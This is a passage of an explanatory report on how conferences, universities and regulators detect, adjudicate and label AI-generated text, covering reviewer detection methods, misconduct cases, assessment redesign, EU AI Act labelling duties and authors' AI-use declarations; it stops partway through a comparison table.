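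Scores rose with the amount of AI-generated text in a review, averaging 4.1 for human reviews and about 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones. Emi argues from this that many reviewers had let AI judge the papers, since the scores should have been the same if reviewers had used AI only to rephrase their own opinions. But reviewers who are short of time may both rely on AI and score more generously, so the difference doesn't show whether the judgements came from the reviewers or the AI.

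The 21% figure is therefore stronger evidence about how reviewers produced the text than about who evaluated the papers. It may still be a reasonable estimate of how many reviews went beyond polishing, since having AI turn a few notes into a full review usually does. In its response, ICLR stressed that reviewers must disclose LLM use and answer for what the model writes. According to Plagiarism Today, the conference decided not to penalise anyone solely on a detector's result. It used detectors to select papers for people to examine, and it asked authors who suspected an AI-generated review to look for further evidence, such as false claims.

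### What each method can prove

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden phrases in a review | A model processed the PDF and its output reached the review | Whether the reviewer had already formed an opinion |
| A high detector score for a whole paper | Most of the prose resembles AI text | Whether AI supplied the argument or only reworded it |
| A version history | What changed between drafts | Whether the author took the ideas in the first draft from a chatbot |
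| Detector results for a whole conference | Roughly how common AI-like reviews are | Which reviewers broke a rule |

Hidden phrases give the strongest proof of AI use, but a conference can use them only on people it sends a file to. NeurIPS couldn't have tested its authors this way, because they wrote and uploaded the papers themselves. The method may also become less effective as more reviewers learn about it and newer models ignore hidden instructions. Some ICML survey respondents already considered it obsolete.

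Others suggested that conferences provide an approved LLM and log how reviewers use it. The log could show whether a reviewer asked for help with grammar or for a list of the paper's weaknesses, which neither hidden phrases nor a detector can reveal. But a reviewer who wanted to break the rules could use a different LLM, which the log wouldn't cover.

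## Student work: accusations, evidence and redesigned assessment

A student whom a university wrongly finds guilty can fail a module or lose a degree, whereas researchers whose paper a conference wrongly rejects are delayed but can submit it elsewhere. Some students have taken their cases to ombudsmen and courts, and the rulings show how universities get from a detector score to a finding and which evidence holds up when challenged.

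### From a score to a finding

In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education. Under the OIA's *Casework note*, a university that suspects a student of misusing AI should tell them in writing which rule they may have broken and why it suspects them, and share all its evidence, including any detector report. The university then has to prove the charge on the balance of probabilities. If it finds the student guilty, it should give its reasons and explain why a lighter penalty wouldn't be enough.

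The OIA lets universities count a detector score as evidence, but tells decision-makers to understand its limitations and weigh it against the other evidence. They can compare the work with the student's earlier essays, examine the file's metadata, or question the student in a viva (oral examination). The student can offer notes, drafts and an account of how they worked.

Universities have gone wrong at several of these steps. In one case from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin's detector flagged an international student's coursework, and the university gave it zero after a viva in which the student showed a poor grasp of the work. The student said they had submitted it long before the viva, and had used Grammarly because they believed the rules allowed it for people writing in a second language. The OIA upheld the student's complaint. The university had shared none of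 its evidence before the viva, and the examiners had asked about the subject but not about how the student had done the assignment.

In another case, a panel recorded that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the viva transcript showed that the student had only mentioned using Google to find synonyms. The OIA also found that the university had ignored its own procedure, which said it would ask for notes and drafts. The OIA accepted a separate finding of collusion, because another person had given the student more help than the proofreading policy allowed.

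A university failed to properly consider the planning notes of an autistic student accused of misconduct. The student also pointed out that the detector had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own work. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct, partly because of the notes. The earlier mistake matters because, if a detector misreads someone's style once, a second flag adds little evidence.

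A conversation can also produce strong evidence of guilt. One student told examiners in a viva that they had used AI to help write their dissertation, although they had not declared it on the submission form. The OIA rejected the student's complaint about a mark of zero.

We can't tell from these cases how often universities make such mistakes. The OIA receives few complaints about AI, and it suggests that students who get a light penalty are less likely to complain.

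How much a set of drafts should count depends on how many innocent students could produce one. Suppose, as in an earlier example, a flag leaves a 65% chance that a student broke the rule, and 10% of violators could produce a convincing version history. If 80% of innocent students could produce one, doing so lowers the probability of guilt to 19%, and failing to do so raises it to 89%. If only 40% of innocent students could, failure raises it only to 74%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a university that intends to rely on drafts should tell students, before they start writing, to keep them. NeurIPS hadn't done this for its authors.

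### Two court cases

In November 2024 Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay after getting help from a tutor in a university support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, which put the chance that AI wrote the essay at 0%. Adelphi found a violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The official who had issued the finding then refused his appeal.

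In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The judge cited an email Newby's professor sent him after the finding, which said the professor had expected the integrity office to make its own decision and encouraged Newby to contest it. The judge also faulted Adelphi for denying Newby an adviser of his choice, ignoring the other two detectors, and letting the same official decide the case and the appeal. The judge didn't rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate.

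The two scores of 0% were weak evidence too, because a family can keep trying detectors until one clears the essay. But they showed that the tools disagreed, which gave Adelphi a reason to look further. Students have also used detectors against universities. An MBA student complained that a detector had classed the feedback on their dissertation as partly AI-generated, but the OIA didn't uphold the complaint.

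The University of Minnesota won a similar dispute without relying on a detector. Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, took an exam in August 2024 that allowed class materials but banned AI. According to *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026), one member of the grading committee ran the questions through an AI program and saw similarities between its output and Yang's answers. Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing, where he had an advocate and could cross-examine witnesses. The panel unanimously decided that he had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. As evidence, it pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in his answers, inconsistent testimony and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals found that substantial evidence supported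 the decision.

Leaving out the detector didn't remove the problem of false positives. A grader who identifies AI writing by eye can also be wrong, and nobody has measured how often. Correct answers to the same exam question have a lot in common, so a resemblance to a chatbot's answer means little unless the university knows how closely other students' honest answers resemble it. The panel did have other evidence, and it didn't have to decide what kind of AI use had taken place, because the exam banned AI completely.

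Both courts mostly examined whether the university had acted fairly and had reasons for its decision, not whether the student had used AI. The law firm Steptoe's guide *AI and plagiarism in higher education* advises universities to treat a detector's flag as a reason to investigate and to let students challenge the detector's reliability.

A university that charges a student with AI misconduct has to prove more than that a reference is false, and cases involving false references have had mixed outcomes. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the Dutch Council of State cleared one student whose thesis contained material made up by an AI model, but not two others. Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* reports that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated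 references. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes another OIA case, in which a postgraduate said that they had recorded references incorrectly, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university agreed to reconsider after the OIA questioned its reasoning.

### Why some universities switched detectors off

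Vanderbilt University in Tennessee turned off Turnitin's detector in August 2023 because of the number of false accusations it might cause. The university had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the previous year, and Turnitin reported a false positive rate of about 1%, which implied about 750 wrongly flagged papers (Do, 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*). At the 0.1% rate that some detectors have since achieved on unaided prose, the figure would be about 75.

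Australian Catholic University (ACU) relied on the same detector during a surge in accusations, then dropped it in March 2025. Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025) cites internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. Deputy vice-chancellor Tania Broadley told reporters those figures were "substantially overstated". According to RNZ (2025), she said the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

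The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If only 10% of referrals had nothing to do with AI, at most 10% of referrals could have led to confirmed breaches unrelated to AI. If those were half of all confirmed breaches, at most 20% of referrals could have been confirmed, leaving over half neither confirmed nor dismissed. Either the documents overstated AI's share, as Broadley suggested, or many cases ended in some other way.

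Broadley also said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't protect a student from a long investigation while the university looks for more evidence. One nursing student spent six months under investigation with "results withheld" on her transcript while she applied for graduate jobs.

Indiana University's Kelley School of Business doesn't approve AI detectors for use and calls them "highly unreliable", according to Goldbach (2026) in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector. In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, the university argues that critics often wrongly assume a high score leads automatically to an allegation, and says it has processes to limit the harm from false positives. It also considers Turnitin's training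 data better than other companies' because Turnitin has a large archive of student writing from before chatbots. That archive should help with unaided student prose, but it contains no examples of students polishing their work with a chatbot.

### What England's regulator found

In November 2026 England's university regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), published research with Advance HE, which supports university teaching. The researchers spoke to over 300 students and staff between June and September, according to the OfS's *Making AI work for students* (2026). McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, counts 91 students or student representatives, from at least 127 institutions, and Goldbach puts the number of staff at 244.

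The report concluded that students can often use AI to do well on unsupervised assessments without the knowledge those assessments are meant to test. It found that detectors don't identify AI use consistently, that students are often unclear about what they may do, and that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student followed the rules. It recommended secure assessments, which prevent students from using AI, as the most effective approach in many cases. It also supported carefully designed assessments that include AI.

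The findings come from round tables, workshops and interviews, so they are better evidence of what staff and students have experienced than of how many assessments are vulnerable. Students were among those dissatisfied. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), written for the two organisations, reports that students felt pressure to use AI to save time or get good grades, and were frustrated that universities seemed unable to tell human work from AI work.

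McVitty found the conclusions fairly obvious and wanted more detail on how to put them into practice, since many universities have little money to redesign their assessments. *The Perfect Storm*, a report on AI and assessment, warns that the approaches universities are adopting can be among the most resource-intensive.

### Four ways to redesign assessment

| Redesign | What it shows | Main cost | Who bears the burden |
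| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised assessment alongside open assessment | What a student can do without AI, in the supervised part | Rooms, supervisors and adjustments for disabled students | Students who work slowly or can't easily attend |
| Graded scale of permitted AI use | What students may do, but not what they did | Little beyond staff time to set the levels | Students who obey while others don't |
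| Oral defence | Whether a student understands the work at the time of questioning | Examiners' time | Anxious students and those speaking a second language |
| Records of drafting | How the text developed inside the recording software | Software, and time to read the records | Students who write on paper or object to monitoring |

The University of Bath uses the first of these in its "two lane model", which requires every assessment either to take place in a closed, AI-free setting or to assume that students will use AI. This removes the rules that are hardest to enforce, those that let students use AI at home to polish an essay but not to write it. Fleming and Harrison-Graves credit the model with making Bath's assessments more resilient, but they present it as an example, not as the result of a controlled study.

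The weighting of the two lanes can let a student pass a module on chatbot-written coursework alone. Suppose coursework counts for 70% of the module, an exam counts for 30%, and the pass mark is 40. A student who gets 70 for coursework that a chatbot wrote has 49 marks before sitting the exam, and could pass with a zero in it. A university that wants to use the exam to verify students' ability therefore has to require a pass in the exam itself.

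Some academics think the sector is overreacting. A provost in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026) calls "going analogue" a poor test of students' skills. Rust argues that the regulator's advice doesn't require universities to scrap coursework (*Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, 2026). An exam is a poor test of whether someone can research a subject for six weeks, but a university can keep coursework for the learning it produces and use supervised work to decide who passes.

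Graded scales tell students how much AI each assignment allows. The best known, the AI Assessment Scale by Mike Perkins, Leon Furze and colleagues, has five levels, from no AI to full AI use. Such scales can reduce honest confusion. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) found that treating AI use as one thing had left students without useful guidance. A pilot of the AI Assessment Scale at British University Vietnam reported fewer AI misconduct cases, but this is weak evidence that students complied, because when a university permits more uses of AI, fewer uses count as misconduct even if students don't change their behaviour.

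Oral defence lets examiners ask why a student chose one argument over another. A student who has carefully studied a chatbot's essay may still pass, while one who wrote their own essay months ago may struggle, as the student in the first OIA case claimed. Goldbach objects that oral exams reward people who think quickly and speak comfortably. Examining 300 students for fifteen minutes each, with two examiners, also takes 150 hours of staff time for one assignment.

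A university could instead question a random 10% of students on each assignment, which would take 15 hours. A student who had a chatbot write 20 assignments would then have an 88% chance of being questioned at least once. Random selection also avoids singling out students whose writing style resembles a model's.

Goldbach favours drafting records, arguing that a paraphrasing tool can't fake a history of thought. Goldbach founded Mentafy, which sells software for documenting the writing process, and so has an interest in this argument. The claim is also too strong, because a student can retype a chatbot's essay in stages and add some false starts, and an AI agent that can edit documents could do the same. Drafting records are better at supporting an honest student's account, as the autistic student's planning notes did, than at exposing someone determined to cheat.

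Karr and colleagues recommend that a university check a student's drafting history before acting on any flag. They also warn that privacy laws apply when a university uploads student work to an outside detector. Continuous records of writing raise greater privacy concerns, because they capture abandoned ideas and working hours as well as the essay. A student reveals less by keeping their own version history and showing it only if questioned.

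### Whether an unenforceable rule is only advice

Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu argue in *Talk is cheap* (2025) that universities have put too much effort into telling students what they may do with AI. They distinguish these instructions, such as traffic-light systems and graded scales, from structural changes to the assessment itself. A rule that allows AI for ideas but not for drafting works only if students choose to follow it, whereas moving part of the task into a supervised room changes what they can do. If a university can't tell who followed its rule, the rule is in practice only advice, and honest students may lose marks by following it.

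The argument is persuasive about grades. If 20 students in a class of 100 have a chatbot write their essays and the university catches two of them, the marks of the other 18 still misrepresent their ability. The argument is less persuasive about behaviour. ICML's reviewers used less AI under its ban, even though ICML missed most violations. Universities can also hold some students to account, as the dissertation case shows. They need to show only that a breach is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than the conclusive proof that the OfS says is usually impossible to get.

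People who favor keeping detectors often see them as a way to start a conversation. Do, who founded an education technology company, argues that a detector's score can justify a closer look but never a verdict, and that any university using a detector should publish the false positive rate it assumes.

Such a prompt is more useful the less often the detector flags permitted AI use. In the earlier example, 5% of authors broke the rule and most of the others used AI legitimately. At the lower published flag rate for permitted use, 65% of flagged people were violators. At the higher rate, 8% were, compared with 5% of people chosen at random, so the detector would hardly be worth using as a prompt.

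A detector is therefore worth keeping as a way to choose which students to question, if the course bans AI or allows only light editing and the university has tested the detector on that kind of editing. Otherwise, choosing students for vivas at random would be fairer. Even when both conditions are met, about a third of the students questioned would have followed the rules. The university can reduce the harm to them by asking students how they worked before it opens a misconduct case, and by leaving transcripts unchanged until it has evidence beyond the detector's score.

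### The school bans in New York City and Los Angeles

The two largest US school districts have chosen bans over tiered rules. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium on generative AI for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

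In school, a district can enforce such a ban by blocking chatbots on the devices, accounts and networks it manages and by having teachers watch pupils work, so nobody has to judge the style of an essay. At home, a pupil can use a parent's phone, so a teacher who suspects AI in homework faces the same problems of evidence as a university.

Pupils may also break a ban on AI without meaning to, since search engines now include it, as Fleming and Harrison-Graves point out. A pupil who looks up the causes of the Civil War may read an AI summary before reaching any website. Teachers can avoid many disputes over AI use by having pupils do graded work in class.

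## Labelling laws and their exceptions for routine editing

Universities and conferences make AI rules for their own members, who have usually agreed to follow them. A labelling law also covers advertisers, news sites, companies that build AI systems and others who have made no such agreement, so it has to specify which small, everyday AI edits don't need a label.

The most detailed labelling law is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark the sound, images, video and text that their systems produce, so that software can recognise the material as AI-generated or manipulated. Deployers must visibly or audibly label deepfakes and certain texts about matters of public interest. The main guide to both duties is the European Commission's *Guidelines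 on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret Article 50 authoritatively. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small companies the limit is the lower of the two.

Article 50 does not require a student who hands in a chatbot's essay to label it, because the duty to label text applies only to published text. The company that provides the chatbot must still mark the chatbot's output, and a university may be able to use that mark as evidence.

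### What began in August and what began in December

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted that July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). It gave no extra time for systems launched on or after 2 August, and it did not defer the deployers' duty to label deepfakes and public-interest texts.

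An image generator launched in June could therefore leave its pictures unmarked until December. But an advertising agency that used it in September to make a realistic picture of a celebrity endorsing a product already had to label the picture.

Nobody has to mark content that AI produced before 2 August, so a missing mark on an older file is no evidence of whether AI made it. For public-interest text, the relevant date is the date of publication. If a chatbot wrote such an article in July and a website published it in September without human review, the website had to label it.

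### Generated, manipulated or only edited

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system generates content when it produces new synthetic material, for example from a prompt, and manipulates content when it alters existing material. Only part of the content has to come from AI, and the guidelines set no minimum share.

The marking duty does not apply to computer code, including comments that form part of it, or to single words, image captions and messages that only machines will read. These are exempt however much of them AI produced. The code that Claude writes for Anthropic therefore needs no mark.

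For other content, Article 50(2) has two exceptions for routine editing. One covers AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing", which the guidelines describe as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. The other covers AI that does not "substantially alter" the user's input or its meaning. Whether a change is substantial depends on the case, including the type of content and the effect on its meaning, style or intent. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

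| Type of content | No mark required | Mark required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Correcting grammar, minor stylistic polishing, translating, transcribing a conversation | Summarising, or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Photographs | Removing dust spots or red-eye, blurring faces, minor cropping, colouring a black-and-white picture | Adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning, swapping a face, altering someone's skin colour |
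| Video and sound | Rescaling, limited stabilisation, reducing noise | Imitating a specific person's voice realistically, showing realistic events that never happened |

The final guidelines exempt both translation and the colouring of photographs, on which law firms' summaries have given conflicting answers. The exemption for translation makes sense if the aim is to identify who supplied the content, because a faithful translation keeps the author's claims. Amazon's self-publishing rule, by contrast, counts AI translations as AI-generated. Colouring is harder to justify as routine, since the model adds colours that the photograph never recorded and might get a soldier's uniform wrong. The guidelines do require a mark for extreme colour changes that alter a picture's meaning.

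The guidelines are less clear about edits that change a text's style but keep its meaning, such as when a model turns a biologist's stiff paragraph into lively prose without altering any claims. Their definition suggests that a material change to "meaning, style or intent" is enough to go beyond standard editing, and so that the paragraph would need a mark. But their example of rewriting that needs a mark involves changes to style, structure *and* meaning, which suggests that the paragraph may not need one. Many people use chatbots for this kind of help, so a court may eventually have to decide.

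The exceptions apply to each piece of content separately, so a chatbot that can write whole essays needn't mark a paragraph in which it only corrected the spelling. This is hard to implement because a typical text watermark goes in as the model chooses each word, before anyone can compare the finished version with the draft. Providers can avoid the problem by marking everything, since the exceptions remove the duty to mark but don't forbid marking. An editor who finds a watermark in a polished paper therefore can't conclude that the polishing went beyond what EU law treats as routine.

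Of the six versions of the scientist's 300-word paragraph discussed earlier, only the one expanded from notes and the one generated from a one-line request clearly require a mark. The spell-checked and translated versions are exempt, and so is the polished version if its 60 replacement words made only minor changes. The generated version requires a mark even though the scientist later replaced half the words, because the duty concerned the text as it left the AI system. The legal test thus treats the translation more leniently than the edited chatbot paragraph, whereas a cap on the model's share of the words would do the reverse.

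### When an altered picture becomes a deepfake

The test for a visible label depends more on the audience. Under the AI Act, a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated sound, image or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone. It may be enough that the content would mislead children or people who know little about AI, if they are likely to see it.

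Many small edits, such as adjusting the lighting or removing a passer-by from the background, don't make a picture a deepfake. In journalism, however, substantial changes to a background can, because they may affect whether readers can trust the photograph. An advertisement that places a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape isn't a deepfake if it doesn't mislead people about the car, but an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is can be one.

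This test fits the purpose of labelling better than counting changed pixels would. Its weakness is that deployers are the first to judge their own content, and an advertiser has an obvious interest in deciding that nobody would be misled.

Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works have a lighter disclosure duty. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor still needs a disclosure, but the disclosure can appear in the credits or the film's description so that it doesn't spoil the work. If a video is both creative and informative, the ordinary labelling rules apply.

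A deployer can't satisfy any of these duties with the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special software.

### A responsible editor instead of a label

For text, deployers have a much narrower duty, which applies only when they publish AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or science. An AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label. Neither does advice a consultant prepares for one client, because the consultant doesn't publish it.

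Even a news article written entirely by AI needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standard, someone with relevant knowledge must review the substance, including the facts, and a spell-check or quick approval isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies. The public must also be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

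Under the exemption, whether a text needs a label depends on who takes responsibility for it rather than who wrote it. A newspaper can publish a chatbot's report on a council meeting without a label if an editor has checked it. A website must label a health article if AI altered parts of it and nobody checked the result, even if a person wrote most of the words.

The guidelines list academic peer review as an example of human review, so a journal could normally publish a largely AI-written paper without a label under EU law, though the journal's own rules could still forbid it. In another of the guidelines' examples, an AI-supported translation of a human-written article qualifies for the exemption once a person has reviewed it. This implies that a publisher may need to label an unreviewed translation of a news article, even though the AI provider didn't have to mark it.

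There is a good case for the exemption. Readers of a storm warning mainly need it to be correct, and they can hold the named public official who approved it to account. Without the exemption, publishers would have to label a large share of carefully checked articles, and readers couldn't tell these apart from unchecked ones. But the law doesn't help readers find out whether a columnist's opinions came from a chatbot.

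The other difficulty is proving that a review took place. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) asks publishers without established editorial procedures to name the responsible person and describe the staff and procedures they use for review. They don't have to document the review of each article. This spares small publishers a lot of paperwork, but a regulator may have no record of whether anyone checked a particular article.

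Staffing could still provide useful evidence. Suppose a website publishes 200 AI-written articles a day and has one editor, who works eight hours. The editor has an average of 2.4 minutes per article, too little to check the facts in most of them. A regulator could conclude this without establishing which sentences AI wrote.

### What the code of practice adds

The code, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way for providers and deployers to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission judged it adequate on 8 July and that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, endorsed that judgement the next day. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). The provider section had 103 signatories and the deployer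 section 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show by other means that they do.

Providers that follow the code generally put both a signed provenance record and a watermark on images, audio and video. The code doesn't name a standard for the record, but IPTC (2026), the press standards body, says that only C2PA's technology meets the criteria. Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document also needs both the record and the watermark.

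Free-form text, such as a chatbot reply that can be copied and pasted, can't carry attached data, so a watermark alone is enough. The watermark is compulsory only for text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Many product reviews, social media posts and short exam answers are below that length. Longer text can also be hard to identify, as OpenAI's tests of its own watermark showed.

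The code requires providers to offer free tools for detecting their marks, normally to everyone who might see the content. For watermarks in free-form text, providers may restrict access to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, and educational and research organisations, because the results can be misleading. An accused student without access could ask for the university's result, since the code requires providers to supply a signed copy on request. The copy includes a timestamp and a hash of the text, so the student could at least confirm which version the university tested.

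A provider may also offer "forensic detection", which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, as ordinary AI-text detectors do. According to the European Commission's code, such methods were not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements when the code was published. That judgement covers images and sound as well as text, and it doesn't stop a school from using a detector. Still, a school would need a good reason to base a penalty solely on a type of evidence that the EU considers too immature for its own labelling system.

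The code calls for low error rates from the marking system but sets no maximum. Providers must test their tools on varied content, including content without their marks, but they don't have to report separately how often the tools flag human text that AI only polished. According to the earlier calculations, that rate largely determines how strongly a flag indicates illegitimate AI use when most authors use AI legitimately.

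It would also be hard to check afterwards whether an unmarked text qualified for its exemption. The code limits any logs a provider keeps for detection to the AI system's output, and it creates no general duty to keep users' prompts. This protects users' privacy, but a regulator needs the original draft as well as the output to judge whether AI "substantially altered" it.

Different providers' detectors also have to work together. According to the law firm Freshfields, an earlier version of the code required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video. The final version makes this one of several options and gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt one of them. Until then, someone checking a picture that looks unmarked may have to try several companies' detectors.

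The code provides deployers with a free EU icon in three versions. Two combine the letters "AI" with the word "generated" or "modified", and the third shows only "AI". Only the letters are compulsory, though the code encourages deployers to add whether AI generated or modified the content and which part changed, such as a face. A label with only the letters tells people no more than Meta's "AI info" does.

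### How other places treat routine editing

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, 2025) and require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) define synthetic content as information "generated and synthesized" with AI, which leaves it unclear whether edited content counts.

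An older Chinese regulation, the Deep Synthesis Provisions, fills part of the gap. According to Conventus Law, Article 16 requires hidden labels on content that people generate or edit with a service. The article has no express exception for small edits, so even a colour correction could need a hidden label. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* describes the visible labels as covering edited content too, but Article 17 requires them only where content could confuse or mislead the public, and the services it lists include those that "significantly change" content.

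The entries below for India, South Korea and California describe the laws as of February 2026, and later amendments may have changed them.

| Place and law | What needs a mark or label | Treatment of routine editing | Covers text? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: AI Act, Article 50 | Providers mark AI output; deployers label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Exempt from marking if the change is not substantial | Yes |
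| China: labelling measures and Deep Synthesis Provisions | Hidden labels on generated or edited content; visible labels where the public could be misled | No express exception for hidden labels; visible labels aimed at significant changes | Yes |
| India: IT rules, as amended in February 2026 | Realistic synthetic sound and images of people or events | Exempts routine or good-faith editing that doesn't materially change the meaning | No |
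| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Output of generative AI, with clearer notice for realistic sound, images and video | No express exception in the Act | Yes |
| California: AI Transparency Act, with a start date of 2 August 2026 | Hidden disclosures in images, video and audio that large providers' systems create, with an optional visible one | No express exception for routine editing | No |

India's exception is the closest to the EU's. Its examples include colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, and it depends on whether the edit misrepresents the substance, context or meaning of the original. California avoids many disputes about editing by limiting its hidden disclosure to content that an AI system creates, though the option of a visible disclosure also covers content that the system alters. The Act does not specify when a heavily altered photograph becomes a new creation.

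None of the differences in the table determines whether a polished essay is legitimate. India's labelling rule, for example, covers only sound and images, so it doesn't apply to a student's essay even if a chatbot wrote every word.

### Whether the duty should be broad or narrow

A broad duty to mark every AI edit is easier to apply, because a photo app doesn't need to assess whether removing an object changed the picture's meaning, which may depend on facts unavailable to the app. It also leaves less room for abuse, because a deceptive advertiser can't avoid the mark by calling an alteration routine. And if everyone complied, people could assume that an unmarked picture was made without AI, whereas under a narrow duty it might have any number of small AI edits.

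The main argument for a narrow duty is that, under a broad one, labels become less informative as AI editing spreads. Suppose AI has made routine edits to 6,000 of 10,000 pictures on a website, and has generated or substantially altered another 300, of which 100 would mislead viewers without a label. A broad duty would label 6,300 pictures, 1.6% of them potentially misleading, while a narrow duty would label 300, 33% of them potentially misleading. The broad duty would also put the same notice on thousands of honest photographs. Photographers objected to this when Meta labelled their pictures "Made with AI".

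That arithmetic holds only if people obey the law. Someone who makes a fake to deceive has little reason to label it under either duty, so most labels will come from people who are willing to be open. A broad duty would mainly collect more information from them and do little to find the others. It would also take up time that small publishers could spend checking facts.

Hidden marks can reasonably cover more edits than visible labels do, since they don't distract viewers and they let platforms or fact-checkers decide which edits matter. The EU's law partly follows this reasoning by requiring hidden marks on far more content than it does visible labels. But a hidden mark can still harm an honest author if a university treats it as proof of misconduct. In its guidelines, the European Commission warns against a similar mistake in deciding whether content is illegal, saying that whether the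 content carries a mark or label should not affect the decision.

Much of the disagreement would matter less if marks recorded what AI had done. An editor could then dismiss a harmless change such as "noise reduction", but would have reason to ask for the original if the record showed "object removed". The code encourages providers to record such operations in a file's metadata but doesn't require it.

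## Authors' declarations and how audiences respond to them

Authors know which parts of their work came from a model and who checked them, so they can describe AI's role in more detail than a mark in a file can. Many journals and conferences therefore ask authors for a declaration. This works only if authors answer honestly, and experiments suggest that people often trust authors less for disclosing AI use.

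### What the rules ask for

For its 2026 conference, ICLR told authors to disclose any use of an LLM, even to correct grammar, in both the paper and the submission form. It could reject a paper without review for breaking this rule. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to have a section on AI use, but authors must disclose only 12 listed uses. Disclosing other uses is recommended.

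The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors to name the tool and its purpose. The committee's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* calls AI spell-checking and grammar correction generally acceptable, but still asks authors to disclose whether and how they used AI. Its *Use of AI by Authors* tells authors to describe that use in both the cover letter and the paper, and says editors may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. By contrast, the publisher Springer Nature doesn't require authors to declare "AI-assisted copy editing", according to *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship (2025–2026)*.

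| Use of AI | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 | ICMJE | Springer Nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improving grammar and readability | Declare | Recommended | Declare | Exempt |
| Translating the paper | Declare | Declare | Declare | Unclear |
| Drafting part of the paper | Declare | Recommended | Declare | Declare |
| Proposing a hypothesis | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare |

ICLR's new list puts more weight on ideas and results than on wording. The scientist who had a model expand 72 words of notes into a 300-word paragraph would not have to declare this to ICLR if the model only drafted text. Authors must disclose that AI helped "implement methods" but not that it helped "create or edit software code", although in much of computer science these are the same activity.

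In its *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025), the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires anyone submitting a meeting abstract to disclose any AI use that produced new text. An author could therefore have to disclose an AI-drafted sentence to AACR but not to ICLR.

### A useful declaration and an empty one

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, collected 13,867 declarations from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors didn't explain the repetition. Pangram classed the statement itself as AI-generated. Mohapatra and Pruthi's paper carries a declaration of its own, which makes a good comparison:

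| | Statement found in 95 submissions | Mohapatra and Pruthi's own statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
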